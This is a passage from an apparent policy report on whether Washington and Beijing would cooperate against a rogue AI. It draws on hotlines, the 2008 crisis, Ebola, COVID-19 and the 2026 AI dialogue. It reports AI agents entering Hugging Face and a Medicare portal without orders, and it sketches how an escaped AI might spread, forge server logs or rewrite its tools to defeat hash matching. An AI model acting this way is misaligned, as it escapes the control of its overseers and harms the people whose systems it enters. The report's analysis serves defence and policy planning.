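Contact resumed slowly, starting with the most senior leaders. Xi and Biden agreed in November 2023 to restart military communication. Milley's successor, CQ Brown, spoke to his Chinese counterpart the following month, the first talks at that level since 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘dangerous’ PLA radio silence, Joint Chief’s Brown speaks with Chinese counterpart* (2023). The safety talks resumed in April 2024. Regional commanders held a call in September 2024, 25 months after Beijing cancelled their talks.

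### Does a hotline reward risky conduct?

The military line between the United States and China works differently from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Under a 2008 agreement, one government requests a call and the other has at least 48 hours to reply, according to an Associated Press story carried by Setopati. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, said the Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but if the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff would promise to check with their leaders and then nothing would happen.

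Crisis calls are difficult partly because the person who answers may have no power to decide anything. The Jamestown Foundation notes that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, does not sit on the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Chinese officers can speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after party leaders have approved what they will say, according to Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*.

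Beijing also objects to hotlines on principle. American ships and planes operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese leaders fear a good hotline would encourage the Americans to take more risks, because they could use it to keep any accident from escalating.

Invented numbers show why this fear is reasonable. Suppose the United States makes 100 surveillance flights a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a collision, and each collision has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a fight. Beijing can expect

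100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2

fights a year. A hotline that halves the danger from each collision lowers this to 0.1. But if the Americans feel safer and double their flights, the figure returns to 0.2, and Beijing has to put up with twice as many flights and collisions.

Some Chinese analysts think it is useful for a rival to feel at risk. A government that shares this view has little reason to calm its rival down. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to discourage moves towards independence. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses two Chinese scholars who consider this successful crisis management because it showed Washington how seriously Beijing took the issue.

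American officials have the opposite fear, that a commander who cannot get an explanation will assume the worst. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said in June 2023 that dialogue "is not a reward" but a necessity. His officials warned that an accident could grow into a war if nobody answered the phone.

Not all Americans share his faith in hotlines. In the Pacific Forum article, Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum expect another line to create false hope, and would rather Washington improved how its own agencies make decisions in a crisis. The Jamestown Foundation reads Beijing's silence as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation, and expects them to answer once they see one. If so, the unanswered calls are weak evidence of what Beijing would do in a real emergency. But to the caller, silence could equally mean that Chinese leaders are still deciding what to say, as they apparently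 were in 2001.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses plans for an AI incident channel. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to this channel, because an American company might test dangerous models more freely if it knew that Washington could warn Beijing of an escape. But ignoring a warning about an AI would do Beijing much more harm than ignoring a call about a plane. When Beijing refused Austin's call, the United States had already shot down the balloon. If Beijing refused to hear which servers an AI was using, its own networks would be exposed for longer. Beijing therefore has a stronger motive to answer a warning about an AI, provided that it believes the caller.

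### Cooperation in 2008 and 2014

The two governments sometimes did much better when a shared danger came from outside their military rivalry. In 2008, losses on American home loans set off a worldwide financial crisis. China owned hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies close to collapse. Henry Paulson, the American treasury secretary, later wrote that Chinese officials had told him Russia had suggested that it and China sell such bonds together to force Washington into a costly rescue. China declined. The Russian government denied making the suggestion, but if Paulson's account is right, a third country tried a wedge strategy on Beijing and failed.

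In November 2008 China announced a spending plan worth 4 trillion yuan, then about $586 billion, and G20 leaders met in Washington. The United States passed its own plan of nearly $800 billion the following February. Each government was mainly rescuing its own economy, but its spending also helped keep up demand for the other country's exports.

China had good reasons not to exploit American weakness. Selling the bonds would have lowered the value of those it still held, and a deeper American recession would have closed Chinese factories. Paulson had also been meeting senior Chinese officials regularly since 2006, so they already knew whom to call.

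The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. The United States sent almost 3,000 troops, mainly to Liberia, where they built treatment centres and trained health workers. China sent medical teams and a mobile laboratory to Sierra Leone and built a treatment centre in Liberia. The two countries later supported a new African disease control agency.

Ebola was an easy case for cooperation because the outbreak was in other countries, whose governments wanted help, and neither the United States nor China could blame the other for it. The two could also work in parallel, so a disagreement would not have stopped either from treating patients.

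The financial crisis is more informative because it began in the United States and harmed China. Chinese officials criticised American regulation but kept cooperating, so a danger that starts in one country does not always divide the two.

### The breakdown over COVID-19

COVID-19 also began in one of the two countries, and it is probably the closest comparison with an AI that escapes from a laboratory. American and Chinese disease experts had worked together since the SARS outbreak of 2003. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 in early 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, so fewer people could hear of trouble informally.

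The breakdown began with late disclosure. Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. The city announced 27 cases on 31 December, and a few days later the police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Several Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence in the first days of January. A Shanghai team published it on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

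The delay in reporting seen in Wuhan would very likely happen again with a rogue AI, in either country. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to fear both panic and their superiors. Managers at an AI company would fear lawsuits. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented.

One early disclosure, the virus's genetic sequence, let companies design vaccines within days. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be a description of the servers it was using and the traces it left behind, but not its weights.

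Scientists then disagreed about where the virus came from. Some thought it had passed naturally from animals to people, while others suspected an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan. An international team visited the city in early 2021, but members said China had not given them the raw data on the earliest patients. American intelligence agencies still disagreed about the origin in 2023.

An AI's origin might be easier to establish. If investigators captured a copy, the developer could compare the copy's weights with those of its own models, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face matched the stolen credentials. That would identify the model but not show whether someone had released it deliberately. If Chinese spies had stolen the model from an American company, each government could also blame the other for losing control of it. So this dispute would probably recur, but over how the AI escaped and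 who was responsible.

In January 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump praised China's openness, and in February the US government helped deliver nearly 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China. The tone changed in March, as the disease spread in the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". He and Xi promised by phone that month to work together, but the accusations continued. Since the two presidents could speak directly, a lack of communication channels explains little of the failure to cooperate.

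The United States and China would almost certainly blame each other again once an AI had killed people. In 2001, they set aside the question of fault because each needed something from the other. During the pandemic, each could close its borders and develop its own vaccines, so quarreling seemed to carry little risk. They would have a stronger reason to postpone the argument if they knew that neither could stop an AI alone.

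Finally, the two countries competed for supplies. China imported about two billion masks between late January and the end of February 2020 while keeping much of its production at home. The United States restricted exports of masks and gloves in April. This step is the least certain to recur, because a program that detects or removes a rogue AI can be copied at almost no cost. Governments might still compete for clean computers and spare parts for power grids. They might also withhold a detection tool if it revealed too much about their networks, as the United States withheld the details of its nuclear locks.

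Better cooperation might not have stopped the pandemic, since the virus spread easily and many infected people had no symptoms. Relations were also much worse in 2020 than in 2008, after two years of trade war. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in cooperation was due to worse relations and how much to the kind of danger. But the pandemic is the most recent case, and the rivalry continues.

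### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

The two militaries have had a narrow form of contact since 1998, when the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. The meetings resemble the yearly reviews under the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The 1998 agreement set no rules for how ships should behave, but the two countries added rules for encounters in 2014.

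Most of the people who attend are responsible for the ships and planes. At a meeting in Honolulu in May 2026, officers from the American Pacific commands and the US Coast Guard met representatives of the Chinese military, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). Participants review encounters between their forces, check how both sides have applied the rules, and agree on topics for the following year. The meetings are not always constructive. The analyst Joel Wuthnow says in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* that presentations tend to dwell on what the other side has done wrong.

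The agreement can make collisions less likely, but it does not oblige either country to answer the other's calls when one happens. After the EP-3 collision, the Pentagon suggested using the agreement to discuss what had happened, and the two sides held a special meeting under it in Guam that September, five months after the crew had gone home.

Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such dialogues survive because they meet regularly, have a narrow scope and are of practical value to both sides. The agreement lets pilots and captains talk about their work without settling who owns Taiwan or the South China Sea. It also costs little and reveals few secrets.

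The US and Chinese militaries held maritime safety talks in December 2021 and then not again until April 2024, because Beijing had cancelled the meetings over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to VOV World. They have since met twice a year. The November 2025 talks went ahead after months of trade tension, The Straits Times reported in *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. A year later the two sides met in Shanghai and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

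### Are channels cut when tension is highest?

*Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) reports that Beijing suspended crisis channels during the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 and after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Trump administration similarly abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019.

Communication has sometimes worked. Haenle was on the White House staff in March 2009, when Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and he says direct talks with the Chinese military helped end the incident. A former Pentagon adviser recalled that the telephone at first "just rang" and that the two sides did not talk until about 24 hours later. Haenle also warns that incidents officers settle quietly never make the news, so communication probably fails less often than the known cases suggest.

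The trade dispute of 2025 is a more important exception, because the maritime meetings continued even though relations were very tense. Beijing seems to cut military contact mainly when it blames Washington for a particular insult or intrusion, such as a bombed embassy, a visit to Taiwan or a destroyed balloon. If that is right, Beijing would be most likely to refuse contact in the first hours after an AI attack on China, when its leaders might believe that Americans had ordered it.

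The other generalisation, that narrow and regular technical contact lasts longest, has weaker support. According to the Quincy Institute, the maritime agreement has outlived broader arrangements, including a dialogue between the two joint staffs that began in 2017 and later disbanded. But Beijing suspended the maritime talks in 2022 despite their narrow scope, along with cooperation on drugs. Cooperation on disease, which was also technical and useful to both countries, had shrunk before the pandemic because Washington withdrew most of its staff.

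Talks on a narrow subject can also be irregular. A working group on crisis communication first met in October 2020 and did not hold its fourth meeting until November 2026. The maritime talks resumed only after Xi and Biden had agreed to restart military contact and the two countries' senior officers had spoken. The pilots and captains may have wanted to keep meeting throughout, but they could not make that decision.

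## Do the two governments treat loss of control as a common threat?

Official talks about AI have also depended on the two presidents. Officials formally discussed AI risks at one meeting in 2024, then did not do so again for more than two years, until Trump and Xi agreed that they should. By November 2026 both governments were saying publicly that humans must stay in control of AI. But they had agreed mainly to keep talking and warn each other, and neither had promised to slow down or shut anything off.

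### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They announced no agreement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and pressure on their AI industry, which chiefly meant export controls on advanced chips. In their public accounts of the meeting, the two governments hardly mentioned the possibility of an AI acting against both of them.

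Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The two governments gave up little, because neither had announced that it wanted to let an AI launch its missiles. The agreement also included no way to check compliance. Still, both governments published it, so they can put a limit on AI in writing when the danger is specific and neither wants the freedom it gives up.

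Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called the planned talks one of the three most important achievements of the visit. He said they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also named misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as the two countries' shared worry. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was vaguer, saying the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. Terrorists are easy for both governments to oppose because neither has a stake in them, whereas a rogue AI could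 come from a company that one of the governments regards as a national asset.

The two governments also described the wider summit differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu wrote that Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine.

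### The September agreement in two versions

In early September, Reuters reported that the governments were preparing the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The first session instead took place as part of a round of trade talks in New York and Washington. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, had set up the AI dialogue under the same arrangement (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

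After the May summit, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the trade teams were taking over discussions of AI. It saw a practical reason for this, since the teams already met often, but expected the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. A breakdown in trade talks could also interrupt the AI dialogue, just as Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022 over an unrelated dispute about Taiwan. The officials in charge are experts in tariffs and would need others to help them judge whether an AI had escaped.

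Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement when Xi visited Washington later that week. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarises the White House fact sheet on the outcome. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and from a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| | White House | Chinese government |
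|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or SI, which both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence, though Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two descriptions of the channel probably mean the same thing. But the American wording makes it easier than the Chinese wording for an official to avoid reporting an embarrassing escape, by arguing that an ordinary coding agent was not super intelligence.

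A bigger gap is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two governments would have to tell each other. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal caused little damage, but an AI had entered a foreign government's system without orders. If something similar happened in China, Washington could reasonably treat it as a matter for the company's lawyers, while Beijing treated it as exactly what the channel was for.

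On 21 September, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to discuss protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading AI dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His first example was "uncontrollable agents", followed by non-state actors. This is good evidence that the American side wanted loss of control on the agenda. It also means that the two governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents before they had agreed which dangers mattered most.

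### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a private organisation, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

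Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful on the same day. He said the two sides had talked at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives, but that there was nothing to announce and the matter was "still a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

The channel was also unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in his speech that the countries were still establishing it. On 19 November, the day of the summit, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported that officials would settle the details in the coming days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Press coverage up to 24 November does not mention a second session of the dialogue or a working channel. Officials may have met privately alongside the presidents, so it is uncertain whether the promised exchange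 took place.

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

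In a television interview that day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The written statements released after the talks do not include this understanding, according to VOA.

Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell how much the understanding covers. Bessent described it in two ways in one interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing to fire on a single truck. He later said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, which would probably allow the drone to do that. The leaders did put other things in writing that week, including a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of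 China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrower reading. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its opponents. Liao supports the understanding, but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans.

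Even the broader reading would only partly protect against a rogue AI, because it restricts the AI that commanders choose to use, and a rogue AI would act without their permission. And in Clymer's story, a human carried out the American strike, acting on a forged order.

### What Washington says about losing control

Trump has both dismissed and acknowledged the dangers of AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported in September that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that he resisted curbs on AI at the White House summit that month, while Xi urged safeguards. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. When he announced the guardrails, he explained that super intelligence "may be too super".

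These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules that other countries could impose or that would make American companies lose their lead. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. On this reading, he would accept a warning system or a shared method for testing models. He would reject a long pause in AI development, and might reject a shutdown that closed the largest American data centres for months.

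The administration's main policy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, takes a similar position. Its full title begins with "Winning the Race". It accepts that developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do, and proposes research on making AI easier to understand and control. It also tells officials to test advanced models for national security risks. But it presents China as a competitor whose influence in international bodies the United States should counter, and it has no plan for working with Beijing if an AI escapes.

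Bessent places the duty to slow down on the companies. He said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, "not a bunch of agents", and that laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". Holding management responsible is a sensible way to decide who should pay for damage, but it is less useful once an AI no longer obeys its developer. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to its competitors.

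By November he was blaming China. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", which he called dangerous. This was not true of 2026, since American agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. He may have been thinking only of attacks by criminals and foreign governments. Even so, the American official in charge of the AI dialogue assumed that AI attacks are Chinese. A government that starts out so suspicious may mobilise despite good evidence of China's innocence, as in the earlier attribution example.

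Other American politicians want a very different policy. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. Neither speaks for the government. But KJZZ reported that Trump announced the guardrails amid growing technical outages in the United States and after an election in which voters in both parties showed that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. His position could therefore change again.

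### What Beijing says about losing control

Xi has been more consistent. He told Trump in September that AI should stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He repeated the point about control in November, and the Chinese embassy in Washington then issued a statement in almost the same words, which the Dutch news agency ANP reported in *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*.

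China's technical guidance is more specific about what might go wrong. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, describes a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. This is close to this report's definition of a rogue AI. A second version followed a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework guides companies and regulators but is not a law. It mostly covers what developers should do in advance, and it does not commit Beijing to telling Washington if an AI escapes.

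"Human control" can also mean several things in Chinese policy, so the two governments can use the phrase while referring to different events. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would count as a failure of control. American officials would not want to receive reports of that through an incident channel or accept a duty to prevent it.

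The Chinese government has also rejected a slowdown. In August 2025 its cabinet set targets for the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who have to meet those targets will be at least as reluctant as American companies to switch systems off.

The governments also disagree about where rules should come from. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep up exchanges with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump rejects this kind of global regulation. Both governments accept the bilateral dialogue, which makes it more important than its modest content suggests.

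### Chinese scholars go further

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, several Chinese specialists discussed loss of control more openly than China's diplomats did. The newsletter aisafetychina collected the specialists' views and warned that these views did not represent official policy.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by the other. She thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow steps such as exchanges on testing, exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. In September she added that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that cross borders, and suggested extending the 2024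 understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead an effective response. Because the institute advises the leadership, its views are probably better evidence of official thinking than a professor's essay would be, but they do not commit the government to anything.

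Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, also wants cooperation on loss of control, but with conditions. Under her terms, China would report incidents and share testing methods if the United States did the same, but would not accept reviews if Washington alone wrote the rules. She does not want AI security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. Beijing might well raise the same objections if Washington asked to inspect Chinese data centres during an emergency.

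Other Chinese writers suspected Washington's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected more American restrictions whatever happened. The specialists in the newsletter are only part of the Chinese debate. The newsletter may make Chinese opinion look more favourable to cooperation than it is, because it concentrates on AI safety and the specialists were writing for a summit that Beijing wanted to go well.

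### The argument from shared survival

The best reason for optimism is that an AI takeover would remove both the American president and the Chinese Communist Party from power. Leaders who expected that would care much less about trade, chips and even Taiwan, and they could return to those disputes afterwards. Neither government could tolerate an AI that was trying to rule it, whereas Moscow could tolerate a Chinese nuclear bomb in 1964.

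Each government also watches the other country's AI laboratories. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and the American government's AI testing centre has evaluated some of these models. Chinese intelligence agencies presumably watch American companies closely. If one country's AI began to behave strangely, the other might have some evidence besides its rival's word.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and two months later he announced joint ones with Xi. No disaster on the scale that the argument assumes had happened in between. If a series of modest incidents could bring the governments this far, a direct attack on both might bring them much further. It is hard to know how much the incidents mattered, though, because both presidents also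 wanted to extend a trade truce, and a promise to discuss AI was easy to add.

A wish to survive can justify racing as well as cooperating, which weakens the argument. Bessent described American laboratories as "our shield against SI" and concluded that they had to keep their lead (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). An official who believes this will want to keep the most capable American systems running to protect the country, especially during an attack. A Chinese official could reason the same way about Chinese systems. Cai sees a paradox in this, because the more each country seeks safety through a technological lead, the less safe both may become.

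The same wish affects behaviour only when leaders believe their survival is at stake. A rogue AI would be easiest to stop while it was still weak, but the evidence then might be only a few odd server records and some stolen passwords. Leaders could reasonably doubt that this threatened their rule. By the time they were sure, a joint shutdown might be far more disruptive or no longer work.

Watching each other's laboratories can reveal an accident, but it can also reveal that a rival is close behind, and that knowledge often made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A government that learned through spying that a rival's AI had escaped might prefer to study it quietly for a while.

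### Chips, copying and closed access

The governments continued to compete while they talked. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's Treasury was thus responsible for both the AI dialogue and a measure that Beijing regarded as an attack on its AI industry.

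The controls could make a joint response easier. If China has fewer advanced chips, a rogue AI has fewer places to run there, and companies that check who is renting their servers might notice an AI using a false name. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States would know less about data centres that use Chinese chips than about those it had helped to equip.

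The export controls would also make Beijing suspicious of useful requests. To find copies of a rogue AI, American investigators might ask for a list of China's large data centres and the chips inside them. The same list would help the United States catch chip smugglers and tighten the controls.

Accusations of copying create a similar problem. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique called distillation. By September 2026, Asia Times reported, intellectual property protection and the risks of advanced models were among the subjects expected to top the summit agenda. An American company that feared copying would hesitate to show Chinese engineers how an escaped model worked, even if the engineers needed that information to recognise the model.

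The suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic models in June 2026 removed one way for outsiders to examine leading American systems themselves. Security concerns may have justified the restriction, but it left other governments more dependent on what American companies and officials chose to tell them.

The two governments might still cooperate in an emergency. The United States restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War and still agreed to exchange warnings about nuclear accidents. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. Beijing has gone along with this so far. It objected to the chip rule but went ahead with the summit. But a shutdown would require more of both governments than a warning system does, because it would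 affect the computers they are competing over.

### Why agreement on the danger does not settle who acts first

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed that a rogue AI was dangerous, they would still have to decide whose systems to shut down first. Washington could argue that China should begin, since Bessent considers Chinese models the dangerous ones. Beijing could answer that the United States has more computing power and that the best-known escapes of 2026 came from American companies.

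In the shutdown game described earlier, each government needed the other to act too. A different difficulty arises if a shutdown by either country would be enough. Suppose, with invented values, that containing the AI is worth 10 to each government and that shutting down costs 4. A government that shuts down gets 6 whatever its rival does. If it waits, it gets 10 if its rival shuts down and nothing if its rival waits as well. Let *q* again be the probability that the rival shuts down. Waiting is better when

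10*q* > 6, or *q* > 0.6.

In the assurance game, a government that expects its rival to act has reason to act too, but here it has reason to leave the work to the rival. If each government shuts down with a probability of 0.6, neither can do better by changing its own choice. There is then a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that neither acts, although both know the danger and either could have ended it.

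A greater danger makes a response more likely in this case. If containment is worth 100 and the loss from shutting down stays at 4, the equilibrium probability that each government acts rises to 0.96, and the chance that neither acts falls to 0.16 per cent. This supports the argument from shared survival. But the calculation assumes each government decides only once, while real governments could wait a day and reassess, and an AI would use that day to spread.

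Officials might not know which of these situations they were in. If Beijing thought an American shutdown would be enough, and Washington thought one would be useless without China, both would wait, even though both could sincerely say they wanted the AI stopped. The two governments could resolve this by agreeing beforehand who would do what and in which order. Nothing either government had published by late November 2026 set this out.

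## What arrangements would make a joint response more likely?

No single arrangement would prevent every failure described so far. A hotline cannot make a government switch off data centres it wants to keep running, and an inspector who confirms a shutdown cannot tell who launched a cyberattack. The proposals therefore range from regular meetings of technical officials to chips that a rival country could disable.

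### Regular talks about incidents

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want Washington and Beijing to set up a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue before a crisis. Officials would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information about incidents and each country's rules, settle how one government should notify the other, and review past incidents together.

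A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, some military and some civilian. The subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who could judge whether server records showed an escaped AI. Godek and Elmgren take much of the format from the maritime agreement between the two militaries. They would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to that agreement and other existing defence channels.

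Definitions may be the most urgent part, because the incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. The two governments could agree to count any case in which an AI enters a foreign computer system without orders, which would cover cases like the Medicare breach. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widening it later. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, so Beijing might accept it as a starting point.

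Talks also need the support of competent agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval alone produces "a channel rather than a process". Someone in each government has to be able to test models, set thresholds and authorise a response. This is particularly hard for the United States because many of its senior officials change with each administration.

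### Comparing evidence without giving away secrets

Evidence that convinces a rival may also help it compete. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of how well an AI can assist hackers. A developer could also use that test to train a better hacking system. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risk that joint work will reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm.

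The Center for American Progress wants to protect American technology too, but would make an exception for methods of controlling AI. It argues that these methods give no lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret makes a rival more likely to build an AI nobody can control. The argument is persuasive for methods that only restrain a model, but less so for those that also make it more useful. The Center also wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

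Investigators may need to share much less to agree on who carried out an attack. They could compare hashes, short strings of characters calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash. If American and Chinese investigators each found a hacking tool on their servers, matching hashes would show that they had found the same tool. If the hashes differed, neither side would have learned much about the other's evidence.

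However, changing one character of a file changes its hash, so an AI that rewrote its tools for each target would leave nothing to match. Short items are also easy to guess. The older address system that much of the internet still uses has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can quickly hash them all, so a government that shared a hashed list of addresses would in effect be sharing the addresses themselves.

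Hashes can also show that nobody has changed a record since a certain date. On the first day of an attack, Washington could send Beijing a hash of its server logs but keep the logs secret. If it released the logs a week later, Beijing could check that they produced the same hash. But a guilty government, or an AI in control of the servers, could have forged the logs before anyone calculated the hash.

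*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a method that would make such forgery harder. Devices on every wire between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. The method is meant for verifying AI agreements, but it would also give investigators a record that an escaping AI could not alter just by taking over the servers.

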